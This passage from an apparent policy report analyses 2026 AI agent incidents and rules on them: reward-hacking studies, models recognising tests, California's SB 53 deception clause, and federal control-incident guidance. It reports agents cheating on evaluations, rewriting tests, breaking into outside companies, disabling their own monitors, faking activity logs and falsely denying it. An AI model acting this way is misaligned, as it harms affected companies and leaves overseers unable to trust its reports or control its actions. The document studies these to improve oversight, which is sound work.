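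A model's evaluation score also depends on the setting in which it is tested. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no record of anyone else's work, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The code requires evaluations to match the way people are expected to use a model, so a provider that expects customers to run teams of agents should test the model in teams.

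Cheating also distorts capability tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on a set of cybersecurity challenges. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating, such as looking up the published solution. If a provider had set a capability tier at 40%, the average model would have reached it without the skill that the tier was meant to detect. Overestimating a dangerous skill errs on the side of caution, but when a pass counts as evidence of safety, the same mistake can make a model seem safer than it is.

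Evaluators also need a way to detect cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to read the records of its own cyber tests, and it treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) considers both human inspectors and AI judges potentially unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can automatically detect when a model uses one.

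### When a model recognises the test

All these figures come from tests, and researchers have found that leading models can often distinguish tests from real work. Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it detects a test, and has found signs of such detection in some of its own audits. This difference can have a large effect on a pass mark.

Let *f* be the rate at which a model cheats when it believes the work is real, and *r* the share of test runs that it recognises as tests. Suppose it never cheats in those. The measured rate *t* is then

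*t* = (1 − *r*) × *f*, so *f* = *t* / (1 − *r*)

The table applies this to a measured rate of 0.8%. The last column shows the pass mark that would be needed to keep the real rate below 5%.

| Share of test runs recognised | Real rate if the test shows 0.8% | Pass mark for a real rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 80% | 0.05% |

Nothing suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves like the model in the lower rows, and its score may be accurate. But a regulator who saw only the score couldn't tell which row applied. A model with a lower score can also cheat more often than one with a higher score. A model that scores 0.8% and recognises 95% of tests really cheats 16% of the time, while one that scores 8% and recognises 20% of tests cheats 10% of the time.

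A stricter pass mark also takes more test runs to check. As a rule of thumb, ruling out a violation rate above 5% takes about 60 runs without a violation, and ruling out a rate above 0.05% takes about 6,000.

The code requires evaluators to use techniques that minimise deception during tests, and it allows a provider to support its results by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. Neither measure yields a value for *r*. Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything down, so counting these remarks gives only a minimum for how often it recognises tests.

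Monitoring after release is a better check because the model is then doing real work. If an agent cheats in 1% of tests and 6% of its customers' tasks, the gap is evidence that the tests were misleading. The code already requires providers to gather information on propensities from models in use, with privacy-preserving logs as one suggested method. But this evidence arrives after customers have started to rely on the model.

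For the decision before release, the AI Office could ask for one more requirement on the report: "The provider shall estimate how often the model recognised each evaluation as a test, and shall state its results for the whole range of that estimate." If a provider could only estimate that its model recognised between 0% and 90% of the tests, it would have to report a measured rate of 0.8% as a range from 0.8% to 8%.

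## California's law on frontier AI incidents

California was the first US state to pass a law on the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers have to report certain incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its own developer. The law carries fines and covers concealment, which most standards leave out.

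### Who is covered and what they publish

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law defines an AI model in almost the same words as the OECD's revised definition, including "explicit or implicit objectives", but none of the duties mentions objectives.

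A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. One of the ten is the risk from using models inside the company, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This phrase describes circumvention by the model, as did the item that MIRI proposed to NIST in 2024 and NIST reworded.

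The law sets no minimum standards for the frameworks that companies publish. A company may choose lenient thresholds, but it can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, which gives it a reason to keep its promises vague. Large developers also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. About every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

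### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

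The law's wording on evading control describes resistance without mentioning the model's goals. On its own, this wording would cover a coding agent that bypasses a locked file, but the casualty and damage thresholds exclude nearly all incidents that small.

The law then lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
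2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
4. deception of the developer by a model, under the conditions discussed below

The first three categories require actual harm. If a model copied its weights out of the company and hurt nobody, the event would not count under the first category, though the EU's code would require a report within five days. The harm requirement came late, in an amendment listed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee in September 2025 that narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Amendments described in the committee's July analysis would have made developers disclose whether they could still shut a model down, but the final law doesn't require this.

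### The deception clause

Only the deception category can apply before anybody is hurt, and a model has to meet every condition in it.

The clause applies only if the model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". It doesn't cover deception of customers, such as a paperwork assistant that hides its mistakes from the hospital that bought it. The word "techniques" helps because an investigator can find a falsified log without knowing why the model falsified it. But Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that deception is notoriously hard to define, especially if it depends on an agent's intentions.

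The deception must also be used to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. An agent that deletes log entries to hide from a monitor meets this condition. An agent that reports "repair complete" when the program is still broken has also misled the developer, but arguably hasn't subverted any controls or monitoring. The wording doesn't seem to require that the attempt succeed.

The clause excludes deception within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception makes sense, because developers might run fewer such tests if they had to report every time a test elicited deception. KQED took the exception to cover the evaluation behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That reading seems too broad, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability and, as Arnold and Llerena point out, apparently not to elicit an attack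 on a real company.

Finally, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The law doesn't specify whether "materially" refers to the ratio or the amount of the increase, and the developer is the first to decide. For example, an episode might raise the developer's estimate of the yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. That is a tenfold increase in risk, but the expected yearly loss rises only from $10,000 to $100,000, which is tiny for a company of this size.

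### Three invented cases

A large developer judges that one of its models could attack a power grid if nobody monitored it. The developer relies on a monitoring program to keep that risk low.

In a test built to provoke deception, researchers tell an agent that a monitor will stop it from finishing its task, and they leave the log editable. The agent disables the monitor and writes false log entries. In a second case, an engineer asks the agent to speed up a routine data-processing job. The agent disables the monitor because it slows the job, then writes false log entries, and the engineer notices a week later. In a third case, the agent can't fix a bug, so it rewrites the tests until they all pass, leaves the change in the log and mentions it in its report.

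| Condition | Provoked in a test | Data-processing job | Tests rewritten openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceives the developer | yes | yes | no |
| Aims to subvert controls or monitoring | yes | yes | no |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | no | yes | yes |
| Shows materially increased catastrophic risk | possibly | yes, because the assessment relied on the monitor | no |
| Report required | no | yes | no |

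The developer must report the data-processing incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law provides fines only for large ones.

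If the data-processing agent had been working on an isolated machine, the developer could reasonably have decided that catastrophic risk hadn't increased and reported nothing, even though the agent behaved the same way. The developer might still report the provoked deception to the state in a quarterly summary, if it ran the test as part of a risk assessment.

### What the legislature gained and gave up

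As with a hazard analysis, nobody has to establish the agent's goal in any of these cases. An investigator can just compare the falsified log with a backup. The condition on catastrophic risk weakens this advantage, because the developer has to forecast the risk as well as establish the facts.

The drawback is that the state doesn't hear about many warning signs. Rewriting tests hurts nobody, but it can be an early sign of wider misbehaviour, as in the British experiment. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a developer establish contested facts before it has to report, when the purpose of a report is to help establish them. Under their proposal, either loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary, and unexpected behaviour and failures of safeguards would also count.

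A wider reporting duty would make serious incidents hard to find among the minor ones. If a company's agents ran a million internal tasks a year and cheated in 0.8% of them, the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker, the company would have 8,000 incidents to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic and aggregated reports for this reason. California could do this with little extra work by requiring large developers to include a count of deceptions and gamed scores in the quarterly summaries they already send.

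### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Arnold and Llerena, it and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California's law does, so the three invented cases would have the same results in both states. New York now also uses revenue to decide which developers count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's law protects whistleblowers.

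New York requires developers to report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But according to Governor Kathy Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer has determined that an incident occurred. Under that wording, a company could spend a month debating whether catastrophic risk had "materially increased" and still report on time.

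New York's RAISE Act creates an office that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White. This may be the more useful difference from California's law, because the office might be able to clarify what a material increase is. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which developers and models the law covers, not to the definition of an incident. California can also accept compliance with federal reporting guidance that is at least substantially equivalent to its own requirements, a test that the US guidance on "control incidents" would have to meet.

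### The first year of SB 53

The number of incident reports filed under SB 53 was not public as of 5 December 2026. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local.

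The published documents have already caused a dispute. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law and its own safety commitments by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

The Hugging Face break-in was a harder case. At the August hearing, an official from the emergency office said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena had been more tentative in July, partly because nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Late in August, after the hearing, the evaluator METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the law's deception condition much easier to meet, so the main dispute is now over catastrophic risk.

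Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting in part that it focused on only the largest and most expensive models, which is also true of SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. By August 2026 it was asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

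### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

SB 53 could still matter to the case because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and a breach of SB 53 could arguably count as one. Two of Bonta's allegations also resemble breaches of duties in SB 53: that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. But SB 53 itself provides only fines against a developer that breaks its reporting or framework duties. The older laws let Bonta ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, which may be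 why he chose them.

The orders probably matter more than the penalties. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. A court might count violations quite differently, but if it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53.

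The complaint describes the agents' conduct much as a misalignment researcher would. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a passage saying that OpenAI's models "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks, conceal and attempt to deceive monitors". Bonta holds OpenAI responsible, not the models. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The caption contains no product liability claim, so the models' tendencies serve as evidence of what OpenAI should have guarded against. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate and that it misled the public about them.

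The technical term came from OpenAI, whose spokesman told Boone that the company was working to address "misaligned model activity", a challenge he said every major AI lab had identified. That claim could support a defence that OpenAI did no worse than its competitors. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, notes that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. But a court would have little reason to accept weak safeguards just because the whole industry has them.

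Foreseeability deals with misalignment better than many of the standards do. A company can keep its ISO certificate by overlooking a known kind of fault, but Bonta's argument could make it liable for ignoring one. But he uses OpenAI's own warnings and research against it, which gives developers a reason to publish less. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators and had disclosed only 27 publicly. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report any of these incidents unless they caused injury or met every condition of the deception clause.

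## The agent incidents of 2026 and the US guidance that followed

NIST left misalignment off its list of generative AI risks in July 2024, but in January 2026 it asked companies and researchers about misalignment as a security risk. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers three kinds of risk that come from putting a trained model inside an agent. First, attackers can feed the model malicious data, for example through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Second, somebody can plant a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes the model misbehave. Third, a model that nobody has tampered with may still threaten security because it exhibits "specification gaming" or otherwise pursues "misaligned objectives".

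The accompanying announcement, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, adds that such a model may do harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". NIST was now describing the source of misalignment in the researchers' own terms, whereas in 2024 it had reworded MIRI's item on circumvention in a way that led testers to look for attackers.

### Misalignment as a security problem

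Treating misalignment as a security risk has practical advantages. Companies already have security teams, budgets and tested methods designed on the assumption that some part of a system will eventually misbehave. The principle of least privilege limits each program's access to what its task requires. Zero trust requires a network to check every request, even one from inside. Both work even if no one knows why a program misbehaved, which helps when the cause is hard to find.

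But NIST asked only about threats to the traditional aims of information security, which are confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data stay correct) and availability (systems keep running). The coding agent that alters its test files damages the integrity of data, so it falls within the request. The system that learned to write glowing summaries of its top-ranked job applicants probably doesn't, because it doesn't leak data, break into anything or go offline. Yet it learned the wrong objective in much the same way as the coding agent.

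NIST did not mention objectives in any of its questions. Its only example of a control inside the model was making the model more robust to prompt injection. NIST did ask about threats specific to groups of agents, which drew the most attention six months later, but it did not include that question among the nine it prioritized for respondents with little time.

In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage organisations from adopting agents. They also agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

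The Future of Life Institute's reply took the risk of agents causing harm without an attacker most seriously. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, called this a "synthetic insider threat". An agent with legitimate access can pursue a misaligned objective without setting off alarms, because each step is permitted. It might pick up a password in one place and a document in another. Colleagues might notice a human insider acting strangely, but an agent gives no such social cues. Mallah adds that the skill an agent needs to navigate a complicated organisation would also help it work out what the organisation monitors. If he is right, agents will get better at concealment as they become more capable.

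He wants evaluators to watch agents covertly, for long periods and in realistic conditions. He wants them to look for agents that collect more data or credentials than their tasks need, shape what their overseers see, set up something that would survive a shutdown, or underperform when they suspect a test. He also wants the most advanced models tested for deceptive alignment, and would not accept any evaluation of them as valid without such tests.

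Useful agents also accumulate data and access, which makes faulty ones hard to distinguish. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, 10 of them have the fault, and a monitor flags 90% of the faulty agents and 2% of the others. It would flag 9 faulty agents and about 200 sound ones, so only about one alarm in 23 would be real. A security team can manage that if each alarm takes a few minutes to check, but not if each one requires reading weeks of logs.

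Mallah also argues against relying on one AI system to supervise another, because an agent that can deceive people may be able to deceive a monitor. He would start with fixed rules outside the model, since such a control "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". He warns that existing security frameworks ignore what groups of agents do together.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the three investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI.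 About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted several days.

METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers. The difference matters because the answers help with one evaluation, while knowledge of the scoring may help with every task that has a similar grader. Højmark and colleagues had studied models that aim at whatever they believe the grader rewards, and such a model would have good reason to find out what that is.

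The agents broke into a company, and some of them faked parts of their activity logs, which makes a more innocent explanation less likely but still possible. An agent with vague instructions might only be trying to find out what counts as success, as students do when they ask how an exam is marked. The investigators had to infer the motive partly from what the agents wrote, and a model's account of itself can be unreliable, as Jose and Stastny's interviews with Llama showed.

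A security checklist would correctly record that isolated agents could communicate, that they could reach the internet, and that nobody stopped them for days. Any competent engineer would fix these faults, but the checklist wouldn't lead anyone to ask what the agents' training had rewarded. OpenAI's own technical report went somewhat further. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credits the report with "good prosaic steps" on alignment and training as well as on supervision and infrastructure, but is disappointed that it contains so little reflection on OpenAI's general approach to alignment.

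### Six more cases

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned rather than attributing the incidents to the configuration error alone. Its reasons were that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

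These models misbehaved while treating the real world as a simulation. The usual worry is that a deceptively aligned model will look better in tests than it is. A model that is reckless in simulations may instead look worse than it is, provided it can tell simulations from real work, which these models failed to do.

Closing the connection would have prevented all four break-ins, so the checklist puts the right fix first. The alignment assessment is useful for future incidents, which may not involve a network. For example, an agent might mistake a customer's live database for a practice copy and delete it, despite several signs that the data were real.

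On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. As ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the company thought the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their work. But OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

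| Incident | The investigator's or developer's account of the cause | What a checklist would record |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | agents wanted to know how the evaluation was scored | agents could communicate and reach outside systems |
| Anthropic's four cases | models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real | a configuration error connected the tests to the internet |
| OpenAI's two cases, October | unexplained, possibly over-persistence | agents had enough access to weaken their own monitoring |

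Every entry in the right-hand column suggests a fix that an engineer could finish within weeks. The entries in the middle column are less certain and harder to act on, and that column is nearly empty for OpenAI's cases.

Meta and Google models also entered real companies' systems during tests. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

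### What counts as a control incident

In mid-October, three federal agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

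The agencies coined the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. The incident can happen in development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

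"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. If an agent acts on a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor, the agencies count its action as instructed, so the event is an attack. A footnote explains that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company without instruction. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised movements of physical machinery.

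This separates misalignment from attack more clearly than any other US government text discussed so far. To classify an event, somebody has to check the operator's instructions, look for injected text and consider whether the model has a backdoor. If none of these explains the action, it came from the agent. But "uninstructed" covers more than misalignment, because the agent may have misunderstood the task or made a mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder after misreading a file name.

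The definition is harder to apply when the agent had been told to do something similar to what it did. Anthropic's testers had told Claude to break into systems, and it did. They directed "the action" if that means breaking into a target, but not if it means breaking into a real company. The agencies probably meant to include such cases, since their examples mention an agent that exploits a misconfiguration "introduced by human error". OpenAI's two agents thought they had permission, or at least acted as if they did. At Hugging Face, many agents may have followed plans that other agents had posted. If another agent counts as an "adversarial source", each follower was instructed, though the group as a whole was not.

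The NSA's press release announcing the guidance on 20 October defines control incidents differently, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026). If an agent disables its monitor in a closed test, that is a control incident under the guidance but arguably not under the press release, because nothing outside the test changed. The press release's definition also covers an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instruction, which the guidance does not count. The guidance's definition is better on both points, and companies should use its wording.

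The definition is also broader than California's. The table shows how both definitions apply to the three hypothetical cases used earlier for SB 53 and to a variant with an attacker.

| Case | Report required under SB 53 | Control incident under the October guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent disables its monitor and fakes the log in a test meant to provoke deception | no | yes |
| Agent does the same during a data-processing job | yes | yes |
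| Agent does the same on an attacker's hidden instruction | probably, if the other conditions hold | no |
| Agent openly rewrites the tests it can't pass | no | only if the change is "significant" |

The guidance covers more warning signs because its definition doesn't depend on forecasting a catastrophe. But it sets no threshold for "significant", and the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. Notifying the government is one of the ten practices, all of which are voluntary. So the wider definition alone may not be enough for California to accept the guidance in place of its own rules.

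Other guidance may eventually adopt the idea. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin published on 2 November, reports on a May meeting where more than 400 people discussed harms from "unintended actions" alongside misuse, malfunction and attacks. NIST plans to update its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and the update would reach many organisations beyond the companies that train frontier models.

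### A specified goal

The October guidance defines agents as systems that can act "in service of a specified goal". In January, NIST had described an agent in similar words, as a model plus software that gives it tools, but had not mentioned a goal. That month's request for information had named misaligned objectives as a danger. The October guidance defines a control incident only in terms of actions, and neither of its two definitions mentions misaligned objectives.

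This probably doesn't exclude any agent from the guidance, for the same reason that "human-defined objectives" barely narrows the US statute. An agent that *can* pursue a specified goal is still an agent when it pursues a different one. But the agents at Hugging Face had a specified goal, the evaluation task, and worked hard to learn something else. An incident report limited to the October vocabulary could list everything they did but would have no term for what they were seeking.

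### The ten practices

The agencies grouped the practices into five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. design and implement technical controls; 2. make the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. monitor for unexpected activity; 4. validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. gather, keep and analyse evidence; 6. limit the damage and stop the agents |
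| Recover | 7. check that containment works, and strengthen it, before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. coordinate with affected parties; 9. notify the government; 10. share information publicly |

Throughout the guidance, the agencies cite the matching parts of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide whose functions include identifying risks, protecting systems and responding to incidents. Much of the advice comes from that framework, as the ten items under the first practice show.

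| What the developer should do | Part of the Cybersecurity Framework cited |
|---|---|
| limit each agent's access to what its task needs | Protect |
| use infrastructure only once and keep agents to intended channels | Protect |
| tell agents the scope of the task and its limits | none |
| find and restrict ways to persist or communicate without permission | Identify, Protect |
| restrict network access, with a list of permitted connections where possible | Protect |
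| write a policy on responses to defined scenarios | none (it cites NIST's incident response guide) |
| build ways to block or terminate agents quickly | Respond |
| expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently | Identify |
| test the control measures before using them | Identify |
| follow good engineering practice | Protect |

Most of these items are easy to check. For the restriction on network access, the owner could be the head of infrastructure, the evidence could be the list of permitted connections, and the item could pass if there is no traffic to anywhere else. That item and the one on communication channels cover most of what someone using a checklist would have recorded at Hugging Face.

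The item about instructions is the only one without a reference. Nobody has to explain a task's purpose to ordinary software, so the older framework had nothing to cite. The item is useful because clear limits make it harder to attribute an agent's behaviour to a misunderstanding. But it doesn't require the instructions to be true, and in Anthropic's cases the statement that the model was in a simulation had become false.

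In the item on weaknesses, federal agencies tell developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They treat this propensity as a normal working assumption and offer no theory of where it comes from. This is sensible advice for an engineer who has to build a test environment next week, but a developer could also read it as permission to accept the propensity as something that can't be changed.

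The item on testing covers the control measures, not the agent. Under it, both people and AI systems should test the measures, but developers should use AI systems only where actions beyond the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. Johnson reads the item as a warning against relying only on AI to restrain AI, which many developers do. None of the ten items matches Mallah's proposal to test whether an agent behaves differently when it is observed.

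### Where the cause in training would fit

None of the ten practices' titles mentions the model's training or objectives. The items on technical controls cover the agent's surroundings and instructions. A question about training would fit best under the fifth practice, on analysing evidence, and the Cybersecurity Framework already calls for organisations to establish the root cause of an incident.

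In an ordinary breach, the root cause might be a stolen password or an unpatched server, and the attacker's motives are a matter for the police. A control incident has two causes, a gap in the defences and an agent that exploited it, and the developer is responsible for both. An analyst who follows the usual method would record only the gap as the root cause and would not investigate why the agent exploited it.

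Recovery also differs. After a breach, a security team contains the damage, then removes the intruder's software and access before restoring the system. After a control incident, the developer has to remove a tendency in the model itself, which may require retraining it or withdrawing that version. The seventh practice calls for strengthened containment before agents resume work, so a developer could follow it fully and still restart the same model.

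The guidance is mainly for the companies that do the training, and they are better placed than anyone else to look for the cause, so the intended readership doesn't explain this emphasis.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, dated the same day as the order on "super intelligence", concerns the company more than the agent. It has four layers: internal controls, internal checks, outside audit and board oversight. In OpenAI's October cases, the monitoring program would be an internal control, and a team that confirms the monitor is running would be an internal check. An outside auditor could examine the work of both, and the board would hear the results.

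If each layer had a one in ten chance of missing a disabled monitor, and their failures were unrelated, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 times:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

But if all four rely on the same log and the agent has falsified it, they fail together, and the extra layers add almost nothing. The October guidance helps because its fourth practice is to validate and secure the monitors. It also calls for independent outside auditors and evaluators, so the two texts complement each other fairly well.

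The layers repeat what Power called the "control of control" and have the same limits. A board can learn that every control was in place without learning what the model was trying to do. But the accord at least involves people who can order an expensive investigation that an engineering team under deadline would skip.

### Containing the agent or finding the cause

Safety researchers mostly saw the summer's incidents as failures of alignment, while security practitioners mostly saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle position but come closer to the security side. They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that investing further in control will probably achieve more than investing further in alignment. But they don't regard control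 as a solved problem, and they concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

OpenAI's October cases support regulating agents' behaviour rather than its causes. The company had the model, the logs and a strong incentive to explain what happened, but it couldn't. If a rule had required it to identify a cause, it would have had to guess. Investigators who disagree about the cause can still agree that an agent switched off a monitor, and a regulator can act on that finding the same day.

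A duty to remove the cause of an incident could make the next one harder to detect. The easiest way for a developer to show compliance would be to train the agent until the monitor stopped raising alarms, and that training would reward any misbehaviour the monitor misses.

The number of routes the agents found supports the opposing argument. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that OpenAI's agents also communicated through an old wiki, despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository. A checklist would list the wiki, the repository and Hugging Face as three separate gaps. If the agents used all three for the same reason, closing those gaps would leave the next model with the same reason to look for others, and it may be better at finding them.

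The number of incidents depends on how many tasks the agents do, how often they try to exceed their limits and what share of those attempts get past the controls. If agents did a million tasks a year and attempted something forbidden in one of every 10,000, and the controls stopped 99% of those attempts, there would be 100 attempts and one incident a year.

| Situation | Tasks | Attempts | Share stopped | Incidents |
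|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| Ten times as much work | 10 million | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| The agents also find gaps more easily | 10 million | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| The developer then improves the controls | 10 million | 1,000 | 99.5% | 5 |
| Or it removes most of the cause instead | 10 million | 100 | 95% | 5 |

The last two rows give the same result, so the arithmetic doesn't settle the dispute. If better controls are cheaper than a better understanding of the model, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, a developer should start with controls. But those controls protect only the places where the developer installs them, while a model with less of the fault is safer wherever it runs. When a customer runs the model on a poorly secured network, the model makes attempts at the full rate, and only the customer's weaker defences are there to stop them.

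Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort that misbehaving agents came to light while they were still "incompetent at hiding their traces". This is a reason to study the causes now, while the evidence is unusually good. Agents have left message boards and badly faked logs for investigators to read, but more capable agents may leave less evidence.

Developers can test explanations for an incident without a full theory of what models want. One example is OpenAI's suggestion of over-persistence. If the agents weakened the monitoring only because it hindered their work, they should leave it alone when it doesn't. A developer could recreate the task and run it 400 times, half with a monitor that slows the agent down and half with one that doesn't. If agents interfere in 12 of the 200 runs with the slower monitor and none of the others, over-persistence looks right, and training them to stop and ask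 might help. If they interfere about equally often in both halves, the cause is probably something else, and the developer has a worse problem. The agents might behave better because they recognise the runs as a test, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

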